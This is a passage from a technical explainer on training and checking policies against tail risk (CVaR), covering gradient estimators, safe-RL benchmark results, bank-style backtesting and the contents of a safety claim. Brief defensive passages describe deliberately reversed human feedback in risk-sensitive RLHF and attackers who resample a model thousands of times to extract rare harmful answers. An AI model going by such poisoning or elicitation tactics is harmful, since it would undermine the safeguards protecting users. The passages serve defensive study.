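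$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^+\big].$$

The expectation is a sum over possible runs of their probability times their excess. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \ln P$, its gradient is the expectation of the excess times $\nabla_\theta \ln P(\text{run})$. Of the factors in a run's probability, only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$, so with $N$ runs the estimate is

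$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (C_i-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^+ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

A step against this gradient makes the actions in the worst runs less likely, in proportion to each run's excess. All other runs have no excess and add nothing to the sum, so the formula discards a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the runs, or 950 out of 1,000 at a tail mass of 5%. It discards even more for the warehouse robot, because runs with a damaged parcel have a loss of exactly 10, which is the VaR, and only the ten or so runs with a fallen rack contribute.

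In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014), Tamar, Glassner and Mannor proposed estimating the gradient from sampled runs in this way. They also noted that the method combines naturally with importance sampling, which helps when $\alpha$ is small.

### Blindness to success

Discarding the better runs wastes data and can stop training. Suppose an untrained robot drops its parcel in 90% of runs, always with a loss of 10, and grips it properly by chance in the other 10%. At a tail mass of 5%, VaR is 10 and no run exceeds it, so the gradient is zero, even though the policy could learn from the successful runs.

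In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) call this problem blindness to success. They prove that when all the losses in the tail are equal, training does not change the policy until a batch contains enough successes to reach into the tail. To address this, they start by optimizing the mean and gradually reduce the tail mass to its target. They also sample difficult conditions more often. According to Mead and colleagues, this sampling requires control over some of the environment's randomness, and the gradual reduction can fail if the policy with the best mean is very different from the one with the best CVaR, because training may get stuck at the former.

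Mead and colleagues' own method, Return Capping, keeps every run. Converted to losses, it sets a floor $x$, counts every loss below $x$ as exactly $x$, and minimises the mean of the result. Since

$$\max(C, x) = x + (C-x)^+,$$

this amounts to minimising the expected excess over $x$. If $x$ is the VaR of the best policy, the minimum formula implies that any policy with the lowest mean also has the lowest CVaR. The successful grips in the example now help. With a floor of 0 they count as 0 and the drops as 10, so training makes the actions in the successful runs more likely.

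Because the best policy's VaR is unknown during training, the program moves the floor a little towards the current sample VaR after each update. It also keeps the floor at or below a set level, such as the loss from doing nothing, so that any run that beats doing nothing still stands out.

Mead and colleagues compared Return Capping with the plain CVaR gradient and with a stronger method of their own. That method applies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method that limits the size of each policy change, to the worst fraction of runs. Some of the clearest results came from a maze with a short path through a zone where a guard may impose a large penalty, and a longer path around it. At a tail mass of 5%, all six training runs with Return Capping found the longer path, which has the lowest CVaR. PPO on the worst runs found it in two of six training runs, and the plain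 gradient never produced a policy that reached the goal.

In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, the policy trained with the plain gradient learned to bet almost nothing, while Return Capping achieved a better CVaR than both alternatives. In a driving task, Return Capping did about as well as PPO on the worst runs, but PPO failed to reach the goal in two of eight training runs.

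In the mazes, the final policy was highly sensitive to the level that limits the floor. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, a level based on an overly cautious policy didn't work consistently, so Mead and colleagues had to instead use the CVaR of a policy trained on the mean. Training that policy took another 400,000 simulated steps.

### Critics that predict a loss distribution

Many training methods use a critic, a second network that predicts the future loss from a given state and action. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of that loss, instead of only the mean as an ordinary critic does, so training can penalise an action for the tail of its distribution. The distributional critic can learn from every step of every run, including harmless runs, and it indicates which decisions are dangerous, not only which runs went badly.

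One type of critic predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes future losses are normally distributed. Its CVaR estimate is $\mu + k\sigma$, where $k$ is about 2.06 at a tail mass of 5% and 2.67 at 1%. With the warehouse robot's true mean and standard deviation, the formula gives 216 at 5%, which happens to be close to the correct 208. At 1% it gives 276, although the true CVaR is 1,000.

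Another type of critic predicts a set of quantiles and averages the highest ones. It assumes no particular shape for the loss distribution, but it can miss losses beyond the last quantile. Tetteh and Fleming use critics with 16 evenly spaced quantiles and average the top four. For the warehouse robot, the exact values of these four would be 0, 0, 0 and 10, which average 2.5, while the true CVaR at 25% is 42. The average leaves out the fallen racks because they make up only the worst 1%, and the highest quantile is at the start of the worst 3% or so.

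A critic's tail estimate also differs from the CVaR of the run because it covers only the loss still to come. A penalty based on it can therefore cause the same reversal as in the blocked aisle unless the state includes the loss so far. Critics usually discount later losses as well. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a loss 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its size. Tetteh and Fleming therefore evaluate finished policies on the undiscounted losses of complete runs.

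*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five critics that each predict only the mean loss, and penalises actions on which they disagree. Disagreement suggests that training covered a situation poorly. When Hou and colleagues removed a region of the training data and retrained the critics, disagreement identified that region better than it did after they removed the same amount of data at random. But the critics can all predict the same mean loss in a familiar situation that occasionally ends in disaster. The penalty also has no effect while the multiplier for the mean loss is zero.

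### How much more training a smaller tail mass takes

For problems with finitely many states and actions, theory gives the cost of a smaller tail mass. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, and let there be $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ training runs. Wang and colleagues prove that for any learning method there are problems in which the policies used during training have, on average, a CVaR at least of the order of

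$$\sqrt{\frac{SA}{\alpha K}}$$

above the best possible. To bring this gap below $\varepsilon$ takes a number of runs proportional to $SA/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, so cutting the tail mass to a tenth takes at least ten times as many.

The proof uses two actions with almost the same failure probability. At a tail mass of 5%, an action that fails 5% of the time has a CVaR of 1, and one that fails 4% of the time has a CVaR of 0.8. Telling them apart takes on the order of 500 trials. At a tail mass of 0.5%, failure rates of 0.5% and 0.4% give the same two CVaRs, but telling the actions apart takes about 5,000 trials.

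Wang and colleagues could guarantee this rate for their own algorithm only if losses vary smoothly. Otherwise, the guaranteed number of runs grew as $1/\alpha^2$. Chen (2026) proved in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* that the same algorithm achieves the better rate for any distribution of losses, including ones with jumps like the warehouse robot's. The guarantee has other terms that shrink faster as training continues but can be large at first. With $H$ steps per run, they dominate until $K$ exceeds roughly $S^2A^2H^4/\alpha^2$. For ten states, four actions, ten steps and a tail mass of 5%, that is about 6 billion runs, so the improved rate has little bearing on training of ordinary length.

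Deng and colleagues studied per-step CVaR with a simulator that can start from any state. They prove that the required number of samples grows at least as $1/\alpha$ and at most as $1/\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small. Without such a simulator, the learner can need far more samples, because per-step CVaR can depend entirely on a state that the policy reaches only after a long series of unlikely steps, so the learner rarely sees it. Deng and colleagues report that, in this setting, Du and colleagues' results give a lower bound that grows roughly as $1/\alpha^{H-1}$.

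### Tail losses of trained policies

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tail losses of trained policies are in practice. They tested five standard algorithms that limit the mean loss, on simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons among hazards. SAC-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each add a multiplier to a common training method, while CPO and FOCOPS build the constraint into each policy update. The budget was 25 per run. Each final policy completed 100 new runs, so the CVaR at 10% is the average of its ten worst losses. The table gives averages over one to four trained policies:

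| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean loss | CVaR at 10% | CVaR as multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
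| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The estimates are rough because each policy has only ten tail runs, but sampling error can hardly explain values this far above the budget. Every policy except CPO also exceeds the budget on average.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. The first used a learned prediction of whether the robot could still avoid a violation. The second added the remaining loss budget to the state and penalised the policy once it had used the budget up. The third set the multiplier from the worst recent training runs, and the fourth used a critic with 32 quantiles. On PointGoal1, none of the resulting policies they evaluated met the tail criterion. As the penalties grew,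 the robots stopped doing the task and the return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130.

The results were much better in locomotion, where a simulated walking or running robot incurs a loss for each step above a speed limit. Here Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, which combines the quantile critics described above with exploration that favours promising actions. They compared it with two of the standard algorithms on eight tasks, usually with three trained policies each:

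| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
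| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

Every policy trained with OQ-SAC met the limit on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, as did four of five on Walker2d. No method met the limit on any navigation task. The mean was most clearly misleading on PointPush1, where OQ-SAC's mean loss of 20 was within the budget but its CVaR was 204.

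The quantile critic did not cause the success in locomotion. A variant that used the mean of all the predicted quantiles was just as safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian also became safe on both tasks when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a mean budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, although they used only one random seed. Both budgets are looser than the 2.5 that would guarantee a CVaR of at most 25.

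Tetteh and Fleming argue that training can control tail losses if the policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's runs stayed within the budget and still had high returns. On PointGoal2, the safe runs achieved almost nothing, and on PointButton1 only 7% of runs were both safe and successful. They suggest that hazards in navigation may lie where the robot has to go, so penalties for danger also discourage the task. A running robot, by contrast, can avoid the loss by slowing down a little.

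Part of this explanation is true by definition. If the worst 10% of a policy's runs have an average loss of at most 25, then no more than 10% of its runs can have a loss above 25. Frequent safe runs are therefore a requirement for passing the test, not a cause of passing. The useful observation is that the safe runs in navigation had low returns. But all the successes were in locomotion and all the failures were in navigation, so another difference between the two could explain the results.

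Tetteh and Fleming changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1 to separate these effects. CVaR was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four and 177 with eight, while the return stayed near 27. With 16 hazards, CVaR was 397 and the return fell to 6.8. But with two hazards CVaR was 116, more than with four, even though 94% of runs were safe. No setting met the limit. They trained only one policy per setting, so these differences may be partly chance.

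Hou and colleagues trained 175 policies with seven methods on five tasks, and 18 of them kept their mean loss within the budget but exceeded it in the tail. Each policy had only 20 test runs, so its CVaR at 5% was its largest observed loss. The loss was also artificial, combining a small cost for large movements with an occasional penalty that depended on the robot's sensor readings. The results show that policies can meet a budget on average and still exceed it in the tail, but they don't establish how often this happens with real hazards.

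In the same study, training on the worst runs did reduce tail losses. On Goal1, a PPO variant that weights those runs more heavily had an average CVaR of 0.05, measured as loss per step, compared with 2.01 for PPO-Lagrangian. Its return was similar, at 17.1 compared with 18.8. Hou and colleagues did not tune the methods equally well for each task, so the size of the difference in CVaR is uncertain. The reduction doesn't contradict Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results, where the losses came from the hazards themselves.

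### Learning from human comparisons

Developers often train language models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study such training when it targets whole-run CVaR and someone has deliberately reversed some of the judgements. CVaR can give the worst runs up to $1/\alpha$ times their normal weight, where $\alpha$ is the tail mass, so at a tail mass of 5% an error in judging those runs can count 20 times as much.

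With $K$ comparisons, of which at most $B$ are reversed, their bound on the total shortfall during training has two main terms, which grow as $\sqrt{K/\alpha}$ and $B/\alpha$. Cutting the tail mass $\alpha$ to a tenth multiplies the first term, which comes from ordinary learning, by about 3.2 and the second, which comes from the reversed comparisons, by 10. Their method gives less weight to comparisons about which the current estimate is very uncertain, because a reversal would do the most damage there. This consistently reduced the shortfall in experiments with four kinds of attack. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than what a language model has to learn.

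### Why the chosen policy looks safer than it is

A developer who trains many versions of a policy usually keeps the one with the lowest estimated CVaR. That estimate is too low on average, even if each version's estimate would be accurate on its own. For $m$ versions,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{j \le m} \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_j\Big] \le \min_{j \le m} \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_j\big] \le \min_{j \le m} \mathrm{CVaR}_j.$$

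The first inequality holds because picking the lowest estimate favors versions whose estimates came out low by chance. The second holds because the sample CVaR is biased slightly downward.

Suppose 20 versions of the warehouse robot all have a CVaR of 208 at a tail mass of 5%. If each completes 100 runs, at least one version will almost certainly bring down no rack, and the lowest estimated CVaR will then be at most 10. With 9,000 runs per version, each estimate has a standard error of about 21. The lowest of the 20 estimates is still about 169 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 would be about 141.

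Training does the same thing in smaller steps. If the program reuses a fixed set of runs or layouts, it can fit the policy to the chance features of that set. In an earlier example, 50 random warehouse layouts had a 7.7% chance of including none with the dangerous narrow corner. A policy trained only on layouts without that corner could reach an estimated CVaR of 0 and still knock down racks at the first narrow corner it meets. Drawing new layouts for every update avoids this problem, but a developer who then keeps the saved version with the best training score is again selecting for luck.

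Critics add another source of error. Training makes the policy favour actions with a low predicted tail loss, but some of these predictions are low only because the critic is wrong, so the policy can move towards situations where the critic underestimates the danger. Extrapolated CVaR estimates have the same weakness when a program trains on them.

As with the confidence bounds, the remedy is to test the finished policy on fresh data, here new layouts and random seeds. If 20 versions had 9,000 runs each, another 9,000 runs of the selected version would add only 5% to the total number of runs, and the estimate from those new runs would average almost exactly 208. If the policy fails and the developer goes back to training, the test results have influenced the next version, so the next test needs new layouts and seeds.

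## Checking the estimate once the policy is in use

A policy in use soon completes more runs than any test contained, and each run adds evidence about the tail of its loss distribution. Banks use the term backtesting for comparing a risk estimate with later losses. Backtesting VaR takes little more than counting how often losses exceed the estimate.

### Counting exceedances

An exceedance is a loss above the stated VaR. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current standard, *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, requires banks to count exceedances over 250 trading days, using a one-day VaR at a tail mass of 1%. If the VaR is correct and the days are independent, the count has a binomial distribution with a mean of 2.5. Up to four exceedances put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Capital requirements rise in the amber and red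 zones, and the supervisor may forbid the use of the model in the red zone.

If losses exceed the VaR with probability $p$ per day, the probability of a green result is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{250-k}.$$

For a correct model this is 89.2%, so the model lands outside the green zone in 10.8% of cases. A model whose losses exceed the VaR twice as often as they should still gets a green result 43.9% of the time:

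| True exceedance rate | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee introduced the amber zone because no single cut-off makes both kinds of error unlikely. Having more runs reduces this problem. With 1,000 independent runs, an alarm set at 16 exceedances goes off by mistake about 5% of the time and misses a doubled rate about 15% of the time. With 10,000 runs, the expected counts are 100 at the original rate and 200 at the doubled rate, which are practically impossible to confuse.

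Some of the bank rules would also suit learned policies. A day with no recorded result counts as an exceedance, so a bank gains nothing from missing data. Banks must explain every exceedance. They must also do a second count using hypothetical results that exclude fees and trades made during the day, because fee income can hide a faulty model. An operator who subtracts a robot's revenue from the damage it does could miss a faulty estimate for the same reason.

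Too few exceedances can also be a warning. In *Taking exception*, Jeffery reported that the largest financial institutions had far fewer exceedances than statistics would predict, and asked whether their models were faulty.

The count has two weaknesses. First, it shows whether the VaR estimate is too low or too high, but not by how much, as Acerbi and Szekely (2017) point out in *General properties of backtestable statistics*. If 2% of runs exceed a stated 1% VaR of 10, the true VaR could be 11 or a million. Second, the count can miss a large change when many runs have the same loss. The warehouse robot's 5% VaR is 10, and only runs in which a rack falls exceed it. If racks fell in 4% of runs instead of 1%, the VaR would still be 10 and fewer than 5% of runs would exceed it, but CVaR would have risen from 208 to 802. The operator should therefore compare the count with both the tail mass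 and the 1% found in testing.

### Elicitability

Checking CVaR requires the sizes of the losses. For several years, many people in finance believed that CVaR could not be checked because it lacks a property called elicitability.

A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule always gives its true value a lower expected penalty than any other forecast. Suppose a loss is 0, 0 or 9 with equal probability. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean, 3, which has an expected penalty of 18, compared with 27 for a forecast of 0. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median, 0, which has an expected penalty of 3, compared with 4 for a forecast of 3. The mean and the median are both elicitable, each with its own scoring rule.

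VaR is also elicitable, at least when only one value fits its definition. The total from the reserve formula, $v + (C-v)^+/\alpha$, is a suitable penalty for the forecast $v$ because its expected value is lowest when $v$ equals VaR.

Gneiting (2009) proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that no scoring rule always gives the true CVaR the lowest expected penalty. Suppose policy A always loses 100, and policy B loses 1,000 in 0.5% of runs and nothing in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 100 at a tail mass of 5%. If such a scoring rule existed, 100 would be the best forecast for each policy. It would also be the best forecast for an operator who picks A or B by a coin toss before every run, because the operator's expected penalty is the average of the penalties for A and B. But the operator's worst 5% of runs are made up of the 0.25% of all runs that lose 1,000 and another 4.75% that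 lose 100, so the operator's CVaR is 145.

The difficulty disappears if the forecaster states VaR as well. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the pair is elicitable under mild conditions, much as the variance is elicitable only together with the mean. For a positive CVaR, one suitable penalty for the forecasts $v$ of VaR and $e$ of CVaR is

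$$\ln e + \frac{1}{e}\left(v + \frac{(C-v)^+}{\alpha}\right).$$

For any $e$, the expected value of the bracket is lowest when $v$ is VaR, and it then equals CVaR. The expected penalty becomes $\ln e + \mathrm{CVaR}/e$, which is lowest when $e$ is CVaR. For the warehouse robot, the correct VaR of 10 and CVaR of 208 give an expected penalty of 6.34, while a VaR of 10 and a CVaR of 100 give 6.69.

Such scores let an operator compare two ways of estimating risk on the same runs. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, argue that regulators should make this comparison because a crude model can pass an ordinary backtest. In their simulation, a model that ignored available information about each day was accepted far too readily, although a better model existed. Similarly, one CVaR for all floors may be right on average, but with separate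 figures for wet and dry floors, the operator would know when to stop the robot. In the stricter version of their proposal, the bank must show that its model scores significantly better than a standard one for it to pass.

### Tests of CVaR

Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, replied that elicitability matters for choosing between models and is irrelevant to testing a single one. Regulators test VaR by counting exceedances, which makes no use of its elicitability. They also proposed three tests of CVaR. The one that needs the least data adds up all losses above VaR and divides by the total that the estimate implies:

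$$R = \frac{\text{sum of losses above VaR}}{\alpha n \times \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha}.$$

If the estimates are correct and losses vary smoothly, $R$ averages 1. With 250 days and a tail mass of 2.5%, $R$ for a correct model exceeds 1.7 about 5% of the time and 2.8 about 0.01% of the time. Suppose the stated CVaR is \$40 million and the losses above VaR add up to \$500 million over the year. Then $R$ is $500/(6.25 \times 40) = 2$, which is suspicious but not conclusive.

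This test needs only each day's predicted CVaR and the size of any loss above VaR. The other two require the bank to store at least the tail of each day's predicted distribution, to simulate how each test behaves when the model is correct.

In simulations with heavy-tailed losses 22% larger than predicted, $R$ raised an alarm in 52% of years and the Basel count in 37%, with a false alarm rate of about 4% for both. For losses 53% larger, the figures were 98.5% and 93.5%. But both tests were weak against the kind of error that matters most for rare disasters. When the true losses had a much heavier tail than predicted and the same variance, both tests detected the error in less than 10% of years, while a test that used the whole predicted distribution detected it in 31%.

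Its thresholds also don't apply to every policy. The warehouse robot's CVaR at 2.5% is 406, so each fallen rack in 250 runs adds about 0.39 to $R$. Even if the estimate is correct, $R$ exceeds 1.7 in 10.8% of tests, because five fallen racks are enough, and it exceeds 2.8, which takes eight, in 0.4% of tests instead of 0.01%. An operator with such losses should simulate new thresholds from the predicted distribution.

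CVaR depends on VaR, and all three tests have to account for this. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* suggests confirming VaR first and then treating the average loss beyond it as an ordinary mean. Acerbi and Szekely object in their 2017 paper that nobody can confirm a VaR estimate exactly, and they describe a test that tolerates errors in it. To apply the test to losses, the operator averages $v + (C-v)^+/\alpha$ over the runs in use and compares the result with the stated CVaR. By the minimum formula, the expected average is never below the true CVaR, whatever $v$ is. A wrong VaR can therefore make the policy look more dangerous than it is, but it can't systematically hide a CVaR above the stated one. For the warehouse robot, using $v = 0$ instead of 10 raises the expected average from 208 to 210. Unlike a count, the average also shows how far off the estimate is, although its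 standard error is still about 125 after 250 runs.

A cruder alternative is to count exceedances at several VaR levels at once. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2018) found that at least four levels are needed for this method to detect faulty models better than counts at one or two levels.

### Checking after every run

An operator who checks the record every day and reacts to the first bad result has many chances to raise a false alarm. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) studies a method by Wang, Wang and Ziegel that avoids this problem. The method works like a series of bets against the estimate. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and chooses bets that have no expected gain if the estimate is correct. In that case, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

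To test the claim that at most 1% of runs bring down a rack, the operator could multiply the money by 1.99 after every run that does and by 0.99 after every other run. At a true rate of 1%, the expected factor is $0.01 \times 1.99 + 0.99 \times 0.99 = 1$. At 2%, the money typically grows to 20 after roughly 800 runs. For CVaR, the payout depends on the size of the loss. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) extends the method to cases where the forecaster reports only CVaR.

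### When the estimate no longer applies

A correctly calculated estimate can still be wrong for the policy in use, for example because conditions differ from those of the test. In an earlier example, racks fell only in layouts with a narrow corner, which made up 5% of the test. At sites where 20% of layouts have such a corner, racks fall in 4% of runs and CVaR is 802. The first sign is the number of layouts with the corner, about 20 of the first 100 instead of five, when only about four racks have fallen. An operator who records the conditions of every run can see such a shift before much damage occurs.

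Tests can also imitate actual use more closely. Eshra and colleagues describe work at OpenAI that estimates how often models misbehave on prompts like those in actual use, but they note that this approach is less precise when the behaviour is very rare.

A change to the policy, a camera, a gripper or the floor can invalidate the old estimate. Losses may jump at the date of the change, but an operator who pools old and new runs can easily miss it. Suppose racks fell in 100 of 10,000 runs before a change and in 20 of 500 since. The pooled rate is 1.14%, close to the earlier 1%, but the rate since the change is 4%. The operator should therefore restart the count after every change. Repeating a fixed set of test runs before release can also reveal some drops in performance without risk to anyone. If many different policies get worse at the same time, the likely cause is their shared surroundings.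 The Basel standard allows for this in rare cases, such as when a market crisis causes exceedances at several banks with accurate models.

Users may also look for failures deliberately. Angell and colleagues found requests that produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. If the probability is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, an ordinary user will hardly ever see a harmful answer, but someone who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one. CVaR's guarantee for changed probabilities helps little here because, at a tail mass of 5%, it covers only outcomes that become up to 20 times as likely, and an attacker can make a request thousands of times as common. Typical signs of a deliberate search are failures concentrated in a few accounts, many slightly reworded versions of one request, and a failure rate that rises without any update to the policy.

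Harms that the loss doesn't include are the hardest to notice. If the robot leaves parcels where workers strain their backs lifting them, a loss based on broken goods stays at zero and every backtest looks fine. Signs of the harm come from outside the log, for example from complaints, injury reports and insurance claims. The operator can also have people inspect a random sample of runs with a recorded loss of zero. If they find no hidden harm in 299 such runs, the operator can be 95% confident, by the zero-failure rule, that it occurs in less than 1% of zero-loss runs.

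### The effect of scale

A harm with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per use, like the warehouse fire in an earlier example, would almost certainly not appear in a test of 10,000 runs. But as Angell and colleagues point out, it would occur once a day on average at a million uses a day.

The clean test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the harm occurs in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs, which would still allow 300 cases a day. A test would need about three million runs, or three days of use, to have a 95% chance of showing the harm at least once. Early use therefore covers far more runs than any earlier test, but the operator learns from it only if someone notices and reports the harm. A gradual release limits how many people the harm affects in the meantime.

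Scale also changes what a tail criterion should cover. If each use counts as a run, this harm hardly affects CVaR at 5%, as with the fire. If each day counts as a run, there is one case per day on average, but the worst 5% of days average about 3.5. An operator responsible for the total harm may want a second limit on the daily loss.

With this many runs, a backtest can also become too sensitive. A VaR at 1% should have about 10,000 exceedances a day, with a standard deviation of about 100 if runs are independent. A count of 10,300 is then strong evidence that the estimate is off, even though it is only 3% more exceedances than expected. The operator should decide beforehand how large a deviation matters.

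### What a claim must state

To judge a claim that a policy meets a tail criterion, a reader needs the following information. The examples describe a hypothetical test of the improved warehouse robot from an earlier section.

- The loss, including what counts as one run, the price of each outcome and the harms left out. Here a run fetches one parcel, a damaged parcel costs 10 and a fallen rack costs 1,000. Injuries have a separate limit.
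- The measure and its tail mass, written so that nobody can mistake it for a confidence level: CVaR over the worst 1% of runs.
- The limit, and when the operator set it: 100, before testing.
- The number of runs and how far they are independent: 50,000 runs, each with a newly drawn layout and a new random seed. Racks fell in 25 of them.
- The confidence bound and its assumptions: CVaR is at most 80 with 95% confidence, if no run can cost more than 1,000. The evaluator fixed the threshold of 10 used in the binomial bound beforehand.
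- How the developer selected the policy: from 20 versions, using other runs. The test took place after the last change.
- The conditions of use: the software version, the types of layout and floor, the expected number of runs per day, and the changes after which the claim lapses until someone repeats the test.
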